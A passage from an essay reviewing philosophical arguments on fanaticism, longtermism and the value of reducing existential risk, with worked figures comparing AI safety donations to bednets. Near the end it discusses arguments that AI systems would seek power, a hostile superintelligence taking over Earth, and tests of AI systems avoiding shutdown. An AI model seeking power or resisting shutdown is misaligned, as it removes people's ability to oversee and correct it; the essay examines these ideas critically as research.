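W is the number of good lives in millions, and the value never reaches 1. In a small imaginary world, we can either save a million lives for certain or take a 1% chance of saving a billion. The table shows the expected value each option adds.

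| | Ancient Egypt added nothing | Ancient Egypt added 300 million good lives |
|---|---|---|
| Save 1 million for certain | 0.091 | 0.00010 |
| 1% chance of saving 1 billion | 0.0099 | 0.00025 |

The better option depends on how well life went for the Egyptians, although nothing we do can affect them.

Some theories that reject fanaticism avoid this result when we know what happened in Egypt, but Wilkinson shows that they still have a problem when we don't. His proof uses stochastic dominance, a widely accepted principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level.

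Suppose one option saves one life for certain and another has a one-in-1,000 chance of saving a million. Taken alone, neither option dominates, because the first is more likely to save at least one life and the second is more likely to save at least two. But the total value of the world also includes the value of past lives in Egypt, and we don't know how much that was. Saving one life for certain raises the total to a given level only if everything else falls short by no more than one life. The gamble can make up a shortfall of up to a million lives, but it has only a one-in-1,000 chance of succeeding.

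If we are unsure enough about Egypt, the gamble dominates because it gives a better chance of reaching every level. How unsure we need to be depends on the shape of our uncertainty. With a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve that gives unusually high probability to extreme values, we are unsure enough if half the probability lies more than 1,000 lives from the middle. So even an opponent of fanaticism must sometimes prefer the gamble because of doubts about Egypt.

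Wilkinson then supposes that the doubts concern the Bronze Age civilization of the Indus Valley, which archaeologists know less about. After enough research, an opponent of fanaticism would conclude that the gamble is no better, whatever the research found. Yet before the research, they have to say that the gamble is better. Wilkinson thinks this is deeply irrational.

These arguments are weaker when applied to real places. We know roughly how many people lived in Egypt, so we can rule out the extreme values that the proof depends on, as Wilkinson partly concedes. It is harder to rule them out for the rest of the universe.

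### Arguments that work both ways

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) shows that the principles behind these arguments also create problems for fanatics. The galaxy argument seems to assume that prospects in a distant galaxy never affect which option is better here. Russell calls this assumption separability and uses three lotteries to show that it conflicts with stochastic dominance.

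Lottery W is the St Petersburg game, with good lives as the prize. Lotteries X and Y use the same coin tosses as W, plus one toss of an extra coin. If the extra coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many lives as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap results. X and Y therefore each have a 1/2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7, and so on. W has the same chances of creating 2, 4, 8, and so on, so it is better than either X or Y.

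By separability, having W both here and in a distant galaxy should then be better than having X here and Y there. But X and Y together always create twice as many lives as W. If W creates 4, for example, X and Y create 1 and 7. Both arrangements therefore create the same number of lives, so if only the number of happy lives matters, they are equally good, which contradicts the claim that the first is better.

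The Indus Valley argument has a similar weakness. It assumes that an option can't be better now if we know we won't think it better after learning more. Russell proves that this principle, together with stochastic dominance, implies that fanaticism is false. Under fanaticism, some gambles, like the St Petersburg game, are better than any result they could have. When we compare two such gambles, we may have to prefer one now even though we know we won't prefer it once we learn its result.

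Restricting the principles to simpler cases revives the arguments for fanaticism. If separability applies only to gambles with finitely many possible results, it supports fanaticism. But Russell can't find a good reason to accept it for those gambles and not for others. He thinks every consistent view is strange and that it is too early to be confident in any of them.

### A thousand small gains that add up to a loss

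Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that a view can reject fanaticism without accepting anti-fanaticism, which holds that it is irrational to let tiny probabilities outweigh a substantial certain good. Tarsney argues that anti-fanaticism should also cover tiny changes in larger probabilities, as when a vote slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning. However, extending the rule to these changes creates problems.

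Suppose a rescue plan will save 1,001 people for certain, and one of 1,000 tickets will be drawn at random. A proposed change to the plan adds one life saved whatever happens, but subtracts 1,001 if ticket number 1 is drawn. An anti-fanatic who thinks one certain life outweighs any loss with a probability of one in 1,000 will accept the change. The same reasoning applies to a second change that adds another certain life and subtracts 1,001 if ticket number 2 is drawn, and to a similar change for each remaining ticket. Whichever ticket is drawn, the 1,000 changes together add 1,000 lives and subtract 1,001. The plan now saves 1,000 people for certain, which is worse than the original 1,001.

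To avoid this, an anti-fanatic would have to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, deny that a better outcome for sure is better than a worse one for sure, or say that some outcomes can't be improved. Tarsney thinks none of these is worth accepting. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should leave some options unranked, so that they can rationally choose either the gamble or the safe option. Someone with such preferences can accept most of the changes, then refuse the last because it would leave them worse off than at the start.

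This keeps their choices consistent, but they may not do well. After 999 changes, the plan has a 99.9% chance of saving only 999 people, two fewer than at the beginning.

### Putting a limit on value

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to have each additional good add less value than the one before, with a fixed limit that the total can never pass. Suppose the value of Y years of happy life is Y ÷ (Y + 1,000). Someone who maximizes this value would stop after five of the devil's trades, with a 95% chance of 100,000 years. A sixth trade would offer a million years, but 100,000 years is already worth close to the limit.

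A limit on value leads to extreme caution about very good outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a coin toss. One gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads but adds one second to the misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the limit, the extra second of misery outweighs the extra years.

Limiting how much value history can have doesn't necessarily help someone who prefers bednets to AI safety. Suppose history reaches half its maximum value at 100 billion good lives, which is roughly how many people have lived so far. If humanity dies out soon, history will have about half the maximum value. If another 10¹⁴ people live, it will have about 99.9%. Raising the chance of survival by one in a trillion is then worth about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of the maximum.

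Saving 0.025 lives with bednets adds about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ if humanity dies out soon, and almost nothing if it survives, because the total value of history will then be close to the limit. With a 0.1% chance of extinction, the expected gain is only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. The expected gain from AI safety is about 8,000 times larger, twice its advantage when value has no limit. Tarsney makes the general point that when survival is already likely, a limit on value can favor even a tiny cut in extinction risk over saving a life.

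The limit makes the size of the future matter much less. If there will be 10²⁴ future lives, the advantage is still about 8,000 to one with the limit, compared with 40 trillion to one without it.

### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this idea. In the simplest version, we ignore every outcome whose probability is below some threshold. But then the result depends on how we divide up the outcomes. For example, we can describe ten more years of happy life as one outcome with a probability of a half, or as billions of slightly different outcomes that are each too unlikely to count.

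Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, called tail discounting, which ignores the very best and very worst outcomes up to a certain probability, except to break ties. With a threshold of one in 10,000, someone would accept 916 of the devil's trades and refuse the next. They would still gamble everything on a chance just above the threshold, but not on one just below it. Near the threshold, a chance of saving one life can count for more than a very slightly lower chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives.

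Small risks also add up. Someone who ignores a one-in-10,000 risk of death every day has about a two-in-three chance of dying from it within 30 years.

According to Tarsney, Petra Kosonen's 2022 thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, raises two further objections. Simple versions of the rule can treat two options as equal even when one is never worse and might be better. Tail discounting can avoid this by using the ignored results to break ties, but it can still be as fanatical as expected value theory about small changes in larger probabilities. For example, it doesn't ignore an increase in humanity's chance of survival from 95% to 95.0000000001%, because that changes the middle of the range of results.

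The rule can also make the importance of preventing one danger depend on the size of another. If pandemics were the only threat to humanity, with Greaves and MacAskill's estimated risk of 1 in 22,000, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would mean ignoring extinction completely. If AI then added a risk of 1 in 1,000, extinction would be too likely to ignore, and preventing pandemics would become important.

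Tarsney constructs a version that does favor bednets, because it ignores any advantage that covers only a tiny part of the range of probability. But this version also accepts all 1,000 changes to the rescue plan.

### Letting dominance decide

In an earlier paper, Tarsney proposed that reason requires us to choose one option over another only when it stochastically dominates the other. Otherwise we may choose either. Suppose one option saves one life for certain and the other has a one-in-1,000 chance of saving a million. On this view, we may choose either if we know everything about the rest of the universe, but if we are unsure enough about it, we must take the gamble because it then stochastically dominates.

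For the $100 donation, the uncertainty would have to be spread over about 0.025 ÷ 10⁻¹² = 25 billion lives. Nobody knows the value of everything in the universe that precisely, so this view may require people to choose AI safety over bednets. However, the result depends on giving enough probability to extremely good and bad possibilities. Wilkinson reports that Tarsney thinks our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is enough for the result to hold for many gambles with at least a one-in-a-billion chance of success, and probably for gambles with much smaller chances.

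The drawback is that the view rules out too few choices when the background is known. It would then permit taking a one-in-1,000 chance of saving two people over saving one for certain. It also makes our duties depend on how much we know about places we can't affect, which Wilkinson finds absurd in the Egyptian case.

### One donor's chance and society's chance

Many experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1% or more, which is not tiny, but one person can reduce it only by a tiny amount. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion cuts the risk by only one in 100,000, and spending $100 cuts it by one in a trillion. A career as effective as $10 million of spending would cut it by one in 10 million.

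Tarsney compares this with voting. Suppose a vote has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding an election, and electing the better candidate would benefit each of 300 million citizens by $100. The total benefit is $30 billion, so the vote is worth $3,000 in expectation. If every voter ignored such a small chance, nobody would vote.

Monton argues that maximizing expected value makes sense in the long run, but that each of us lives only once and may never see a long shot succeed. Wilkinson replies that the state of the world depends on the choices of countless people, and if they all take good long shots, some will succeed.

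This reply works better for separate gambles than for AI safety. If ten million donors each pay for a different medical long shot, some of the donors will probably save lives. If they all give $100 to AI safety, they are betting on the same event, and there is still a 99.999% chance that their $1 billion changes nothing. Voters are in a stronger position, because together they are certain to decide the election.

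How much society can achieve also depends on the size of the risk. If the risk is 0.1%, even eliminating it has only a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the risk is 5%, removing a fifth of it has a one-in-100 chance.

A donor who wants to know what $100 will achieve should use their own probability, because giving $100 doesn't cause anyone else to give. But society's probability is a useful check on the donor's rule. If the shares are equally effective, a rule can't be right when it implies that a government should spend $1 billion but that each of ten million citizens should not pay a $100 share.

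### Which AI decisions need fanaticism

No real decision strictly depends on fanaticism, because fanaticism is a claim about every probability above zero. Someone could act on chances of one in a trillion and still refuse to act on chances of one in 10³⁰. But some decisions about AI rely on much smaller chances than others, or require giving up much more for them.

A government that can cut its risk of catastrophe from 5% to 1% by waiting has a one-in-25 chance of preventing one. Someone might object to the wait because people will die during it, but not because the chance is too small. The case for a rich country to spend $1 billion on AI safety relies on a chance of one in 100,000, but it doesn't depend on a vast future, since the lives of the country's present citizens are enough to justify the cost.

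A donor who chooses AI safety over bednets to protect future people has to act on a one-in-a-trillion chance. But the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives assumes only that humanity survives on Earth for as long as a typical species does.

The main estimate of 10²⁴ lives can also rest on a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the Milky Way. If so, the donor's $100 has about a one in 10²⁴ chance of making that future happen. Someone who uses this estimate to argue that $100 saves a trillion lives is much closer to Pascal's position with the mugger.

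Long shots are most troubling when they require a large and certain sacrifice. Suppose that waiting twenty years would cut the government's risk only from 5% to 4.99999%, or by one in 10 million. A voter might act on the same chance, but voting takes only an hour. About 1.2 billion people would die during the wait, and the lower risk would save, on average, 800 of the people now alive. If humanity could otherwise flourish for a billion years, Bostrom's calculation would still favor waiting, because the lower risk is worth five times as much as the twenty years lost. Someone who rejects fanaticism can refuse to wait in this case and still support a wait that cuts the risk to 1%.

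## Whether present actions can predictably change the far future

A delay that cuts the risk of extinction from 5% to 1% helps people in the far future only if humanity also survives later dangers. If every later century is very risky, humanity will probably die out before then anyway. We may also be unable to tell whether our choices make the far future better or worse. For either reason, someone who gives future people the same weight as people alive today, and is willing to act on small chances, can still reject strong longtermism.

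### Why high risk makes survival worth less

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts with a simple model. Every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction, and a century counts only if humanity survives it. As with a constant yearly risk of extinction, the chances of surviving each successive century add up to (1 − r) ÷ r, so the expected value of the future is:

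v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose we can cut this century's risk by a fraction f without changing any later risk. A cut from 20% to 18%, for example, has an f of 0.1. Our chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, and if we survive, we gain this century plus the expected value of everything after it:

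f × r × [v + v(1 − r) ÷ r] = f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

When risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the future we save is shorter in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel out. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%, and removing all of it is worth only one century.

This is awkward for writers who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Ord, for example, puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

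It also changes the government's choice about when to deploy its AI system. If humanity faces a 20% risk in every century after deployment, the survivors can expect four more centuries. Cutting the risk from deployment by four percentage points then adds 0.16 centuries, or 16 years, to humanity's expected future. That is a modest gain compared with a twenty-year delay and 1.2 billion deaths. If the later risk is only 0.01% per century, the same cut adds about 400 centuries.

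Later centuries may be worth more than this one, because more people will be alive or people will live better. Thorstad tries several rates of growth in value, and the table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth at each rate, measured in centuries like the present one.

| How value grows with time | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
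| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth matters enormously when risk is low but much less when it is high, because humanity will then probably not survive to see the most valuable centuries. Permanently reducing risk doesn't help much either. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century is worth about half a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

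### A time of perils

The way to combine high risk today with a vast future is to suppose that the danger will pass. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, surviving this century gains about 10,000 centuries, and a cut of f is worth:

f × 0.2 × 10,000 × v = 2,000 × f × v

This is 2,000 times as much as in the simple model. The astronomer Carl Sagan introduced the idea that humanity must get through a short period of great danger, which he called the time of perils. Thorstad concludes that anyone who thinks risk is high today must rely on this hypothesis to argue that reducing risk has astronomical value. The perils must also be short, and humanity must be almost completely safe afterward. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20% per century until the perils end.

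| Risk per century afterward | Perils last 1 century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe if she survives the weekend, so she should do a great deal to stay alive. The other has to survive a whole year, so he will almost certainly die whatever he does and might do better to enjoy the days he has.

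Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives corresponds to a later risk of about 0.01% per century, with ten billion lives per century. The next table repeats their comparison for higher risks. Spending the same $100 on bednets saves 0.025 lives.

| Risk in each later century | Expected lives if we survive | Lives saved by $100 of AI safety | Lives saved by $100 of pandemic prevention |
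|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.05 | 0.000009 |
| 1% | 10¹² | 1 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1% | 10¹³ | 10 | 0.002 |
| 0.01% | 10¹⁴ | 100 | 0.02 |

A permanent risk of 20% reduces AI safety's advantage over bednets from a factor of 4,000 to a factor of two. That difference means little when nobody has good evidence of what $100 spent on AI safety achieves. Most of the remaining benefit goes to people in the next few centuries.

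### Will the danger pass?

No asteroid or volcano could destroy several planets at once, so some people expect space settlement to end the perils. But Thorstad points out that natural disasters are a tiny part of the risk. Ord puts the natural risk this century at about one in 10,000 and the total risk at one in six. Settlements on Mars would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth, or from terrorists who could send a pathogen there. Settlements around distant stars would have years of warning, but people will not live there for a very long time.

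Others expect humanity to become wiser. Ord hopes that civilization will develop virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither Ord nor Sagan explains why this should happen soon or how it would make us so much safer. A world government would have more reason than any single country to prevent extinction, because it would care about everyone. But India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a world government would care about fewer than seven times as many people as either of them does. Lowering the risk from 20% to 0.01% requires a 2,000-fold reduction. A sevenfold stronger motive might reduce risk by more or less than sevenfold, but Thorstad is right that nobody has shown how better institutions would achieve a 2,000-fold reduction.

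An economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a more detailed reason. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety. Under some assumptions, risk rises for a while and then falls toward zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has three doubts:

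- In the model, consumption creates the danger, whereas most of the danger from AI and engineered pathogens comes from new technology.
- Safety technology can be dangerous too. A system that can push asteroids away from the Earth can also push them toward it.
- The model assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety. In reality, each country has an incentive to leave the cost to others.

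Thorstad sets aside the possibility that matters most for AI, that a very capable system might protect us by detecting new pathogens, enforcing treaties and stopping anyone from building a dangerous rival. AI would then be the greatest danger, but it would also bring the period of high risk to an early end. To keep the risk at 0.01% per century, however, both the system and whoever controlled it would have to remain reliable for thousands of centuries.

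Longtermists don't need to think that any of this is likely. If there is a 10% chance that the risk will fall to 0.01% after this century and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20%, cutting today's risk is still worth about 200 times as much as in the simple model. A critic can avoid this result only by being extremely confident that humanity will never reach lasting safety. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years.

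The same reply suggests that a constant risk might be lower than critics assume. This helps the longtermist less, because if the risk is the same in every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, however low the risk is. The longtermist needs some chance that the risk is high now and will be low later.

### Three errors in published estimates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that well-known estimates of the value of preventing extinction are far too high. The journal *Ethics* published a later version in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

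Existential risk over the whole future accumulates across many centuries, so it is a mistake to treat it as a single risk that we can reduce today. In 2013, Bostrom calculated that if Earth has a population of one billion for another billion years, there will be 10¹⁶ more lives. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth 100 million lives. But a billion years contains ten million centuries, and to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving them all, humanity would need a risk below about two in a million in every one. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than many longtermists think the risk is now. People alive today have little control over the risks of distant centuries.

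Someone can avoid this mistake by multiplying the cut in today's risk by the number of lives that humanity can expect, as Greaves and MacAskill do. But that number must allow for later dangers, and leaving them out is Thorstad's next complaint. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 what it would cost to save a year of life by spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years with a population of ten billion. Thorstad recalculates their results with other dangers included. For one of their three estimates of the biological risk, between 5 and 14 in 100,000 per century, the cost per year of life is:

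| | Total risk of 20% per century | Total risk of 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, ignoring other dangers | $18–50 | $18–50 |
| Biological risk falls by 1% in every century | $7,100–20,000 | $18–50 |
| Biological risk falls by 1% in this century only | $35,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |

The best global health charities, such as those that distribute bednets, save a year of life for about $100. The spending looks more cost-effective than that in the original estimate, but much less cost-effective if it affects only this century.

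The remaining mistake is to assume that humanity will have as many people as its environment can support. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in most rich countries the average has been below two for decades. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the world average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. With that many future people, $100 spent on AI safety would save at most 0.03 lives, about as many as $100 spent on bednets.

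Thorstad considers two reasons why birth rates might recover. Groups that have many children could become a larger share of the population, and technology could make raising children easier. He doubts both, because birth rates are falling even in the groups with the most children, and washing machines and shorter working hours have not stopped the decline. But a projection of 30 billion future people assumes that birth rates stay low for many centuries, and critics who think the far future is hard to predict should not put much trust in that assumption either.

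Digital minds could make these projections irrelevant, because they could multiply without anyone deciding to raise a child. Thorstad notes that designers could also give them a desire to expand. If such minds count morally, the size of the future population depends more on who builds them than on human birth rates.

### How quickly effects fade

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) asks how long a benefit must last for work on the far future to do more good than ordinary charity. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programs would provide 10,000 years of healthy life in the near future. Reducing existential risk would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilization exists in the year 3022, which Tarsney treats as the start of the far future.

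Later events can cancel this benefit. If we save humanity now and a war destroys it in the year 9000, our success makes no difference after that date. If humanity dies out and another intelligent species takes its place, our failure may stop mattering too. Tarsney assumes that such events occur at a constant yearly rate r, so the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). The expected benefit is:

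p × ∫ [value on Earth + value per star × number of stars settled by time t] × e^(−rt) dt

The integral adds up the value over time until the last stars burn out, about 10¹⁴ years from now. Tarsney mostly chooses numbers that are unfavorable to longtermism:

- p, the increase in the chance of surviving until 3022, is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they could raise that chance by one percentage point. One million dollars buys about two trillionths of all that work.
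- Civilization on Earth produces six billion years of healthy life every year, and each settled star adds 300 million.
- Settlement begins in 3022 and spreads in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of stars grows roughly with the cube of time.

The table shows the benefit of reducing existential risk as a multiple of the benefit of public health.

| Yearly rate of canceling events | Humanity settles space | Humanity stays on Earth |
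|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |

If humanity settles space, longtermist spending does more expected good than near-term spending as long as r, the rate of events that would cancel its effect, is below about 1 in 7,400 a year. Without space settlement, r has to be below about 1 in 83 million, which Tarsney thinks would take great optimism. With settlement, a tenfold fall in r can raise the benefit 10,000-fold, because the benefit lasts longer and reaches many more stars. When r is 1 in 100,000, about 99% of the benefit arrives within a million years, so Tarsney suggests that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years instead of billions.

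The speed of settlement also matters. Thorstad argues that colonists would stay on a new planet until it became crowded, which he supposes would take a thousand years. If the next star is five light-years away, humanity spreads at only 0.5% of the speed of light. The rate of canceling events then has to be below about 1 in 69,000 a year for longtermist spending to be the better choice.

Tarsney's p is also extremely low. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 million spent on AI safety cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10⁻⁸, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's p. At that value, AI safety would beat public health even if humanity never left Earth, as long as the yearly rate of canceling events stayed below about 0.6% and nothing else was likely to destroy humanity before 3022.

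Nobody knows r, so Tarsney also considers uncertainty about its value. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a one-in-1,000 chance that r is as low as one in a million. Those possibilities alone make the longtermist option 47 times as good as public health. Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives his challenge for people who maximize expected value, but perhaps only by relying on very small probabilities.

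### When we can't tell good effects from bad

Tarsney assumes that we know which outcome to aim for and can give each possibility a probability. The problem of cluelessness arises when we have no grounds for saying whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance.

Almost everything we do changes who is born later, so the effects we can foresee may be a tiny part of the total. The philosopher James Lenman raised this problem in 2000 as an objection to judging acts by their consequences. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a woman's life, and one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler.

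Greaves replied in 2016 that many of these cases are simple. Helping someone cross the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might not helping, and we have no evidence that either is more likely. She thinks we can reasonably treat such possibilities as canceling out and act on the effects we can foresee.

Other cases are complex because we have evidence on both sides and no good way to weigh it. Saving children from malaria affects how many people there will be, and a larger population could bring more innovation or more pressure on scarce resources. Similarly, AI safety research might prevent a catastrophe, or it might make AI systems more useful and so encourage companies to build dangerous ones sooner.

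In complex cases, a single probability may be more precise than our evidence justifies, so some philosophers use a range instead. Suppose a program does 10 units of good now and will eventually cause either a million units of good or a million units of harm. If the chance of good is exactly 50%, the expected long-run effects cancel out and the program is worth 10. But if the evidence supports any chance from 49% to 51%, the expected total could be anywhere from −19,990 to 20,010. Someone who requires an option to be better across the whole range can't say that the program is better than doing nothing, even if its near-term benefit doubled.

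DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we also face possibilities we have never thought of. Someone who tried to foresee the long-run effects of physics research in 1900 could not have accounted for nuclear weapons. DiGiovanni doubts that our intuitions can allow for such gaps precisely enough. He concludes that someone who wants to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live, should suspend judgment about which strategy is best.

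*Cluelessness*, an online summary of the argument, explains that the conclusion is only about what impartial altruism can tell us. We could still have reasons to keep promises, look after our families or refuse to harm people, so the argument doesn't imply that nothing we do matters.

Longtermists often reply that preventing extinction is an exception, because we can know that humanity must survive to have a future without predicting what people will do in a million years. But this reply assumes that the future will be good on balance, and someone who is clueless about that is also clueless about whether survival is good. Thorstad adds that if earlier calculations left out three important factors, there are probably others that nobody has noticed yet.

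Another reply is that we can have good reasons to act without knowing everything relevant. A chess player can sensibly move a piece to protect the king without knowing what a perfect player would do. But chess players learn which moves tend to work from thousands of games, while nobody has seen the result of even one attempt to improve the next million years.

It is also hard to say how much ignorance should make someone suspend judgment. Few people think an investor should do so merely because some future events are unimaginable. If best guesses are good enough for investments but too crude for the far future, there must be a boundary between the two, and DiGiovanni's critics think he hasn't shown where it is.

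Cluelessness doesn't by itself favor people alive now, because bednets have unknown long-run effects too. Favoring people alive now requires a further step that philosophers call bracketing, in which we set aside the effects we can't assess and decide based on the rest. The decision would then depend on the lives that bednets save now.

One difficulty is that bracketing can depend on how we divide up the effects. Suppose a flood will kill 11 people in one of two valleys, and a barrier would divert it to the other valley, where it would kill 10. We have no idea which valley it is heading for. If we consider each valley separately, we can't say whether the barrier helps the people there, so we set both valleys aside and have no reason to build it. But we know that the barrier saves one life across the two valleys together.

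In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), DiGiovanni applies the idea to moral views. If impartial altruism gives no verdict, someone who also gives some weight to other moral views can choose based on those views.

### How well people foresee the future

Tarsney reviews the research on forecasting and finds little to encourage longtermists. Forecasts become less accurate over longer periods, and in one study of technology forecasts, the long-term ones were less accurate than random guesses. In Philip Tetlock's research on political experts, accuracy fell toward chance, but stayed above it, for forecasts about five years ahead.

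This evidence covers years and decades. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts for more than a century ahead that could be used to measure accuracy. Many older forecasts are also too vague to score. We can still be confident about some long-term outcomes, such as an extinct species staying extinct, even if we have a poor record at predicting particular events. That record counts more against plans that depend on how a particular government or moral movement will develop over several centuries.

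Forecasts of human extinction from AI vary widely. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts debated with superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting nearer events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the groups' forecasts.

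The institute then invited people who were especially worried or especially skeptical to spend eight weeks exploring their disagreement. According to its 2024 report, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% afterward, compared with 0.12% for the skeptics.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked some of the short-term forecasts from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given about a 2% chance, and experts about 9%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. But the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and people with high estimates of long-term risk did no better or worse than people with low ones. Their records therefore give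 us little reason to trust one group's extinction estimates over the other's.

AI safety work is about eight times as valuable if the risk of AI extinction this century is 3% rather than 0.38%, assuming the work removes the same share of the risk in either case. Its value can differ by a factor of 2,000 depending on whether the risk in each later century is 20% or 0.01%, so agreement about AI extinction this century would leave most of the dispute unresolved.

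### Doubts about power-seeking AI

Many longtermists regard AI as the greatest existential risk of this century, partly because they expect AI systems to seek power. Power is useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals might all try to take it from us. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this reasoning skips some steps, because a system that could benefit from power might not pursue it, or might not pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

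Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most possible goals favor gaining power. Thorstad focuses on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It shows that, among the ways of reassigning an AI system's values to different outcomes, at least as many favor keeping options open as favor being shut down. Thorstad replies that training doesn't pick values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old woman than to help her across the street, but that doesn't make a well-raised person likely to harm her.

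He also thinks the known examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal come from systems too simple to be very informative. One system learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. By contrast, when he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and one answer in a conversation doesn't show what a more capable system would do if it could act on its own.

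Thorstad argues only that the case for power-seeking is incomplete, not that AI is safe. But if his doubts lead someone to lower their estimate of AI risk, AI safety becomes less valuable to them. Suppose they think the total risk is 20% in every century, with ten percentage points from AI, and then lower their estimate of AI's share to one point. Cutting AI risk by a tenth this century was worth 0.05 centuries and is now worth about 0.009. The value falls by a factor of 5.5 instead of ten because the total risk is now 11% and humanity can expect a longer future. For the same reason, removing a percentage point of pandemic risk becomes almost twice as valuable.

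### Observations that would narrow the dispute

How well societies handle new dangers could provide evidence about the time of perils. Lasting safety would look more likely if AI systems helped defenders find dangerous pathogens and software flaws faster than attackers could exploit them, and near-disasters became rarer as technology improved. It would look less likely if each solution brought a new danger of about the same size.

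Historians could help estimate how quickly effects fade by taking a large sample of laws, charities and institutions created two or three centuries ago, including ones that failed, and measuring how many still do what their creators intended. This would test whether projects that aim to improve values or governments have lasting effects, but it would not tell us how long the effects of preventing extinction last. Demographers will learn more about future population by watching whether countries with very low birth rates recover or keep shrinking over several generations.

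Forecasters could publish precise predictions for 10, 25 and 50 years ahead and keep them on record for others to score. Experiments that give capable AI systems realistic chances to gain access or avoid shutdown would provide better evidence about power-seeking than asking the systems what they would do.

Cluelessness is harder to test, because it partly concerns how precise our probabilities ought to be. But researchers could record their verdicts on a set of AI safety projects and review them every few years. Acting on best guesses would be more reasonable if new considerations usually changed the estimated size of a benefit and seldom turned it into a harm. Frequent reversals would strengthen the case for suspending judgment.

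## Whether AI is a single turning point for the whole future

Suppose forecasters could say exactly how much each AI policy would change the probability of a catastrophe. Ranking policies by that number alone would make sense only if AI really is a single fork in history, as in the two-branch model. That picture combines five assumptions:

- One moment. The long-run future depends on a single event, the arrival of very capable AI.
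- Two outcomes. Every future is either good or bad, and all the good ones are about equally good.
- Permanence. Once history takes one branch, it stays there.
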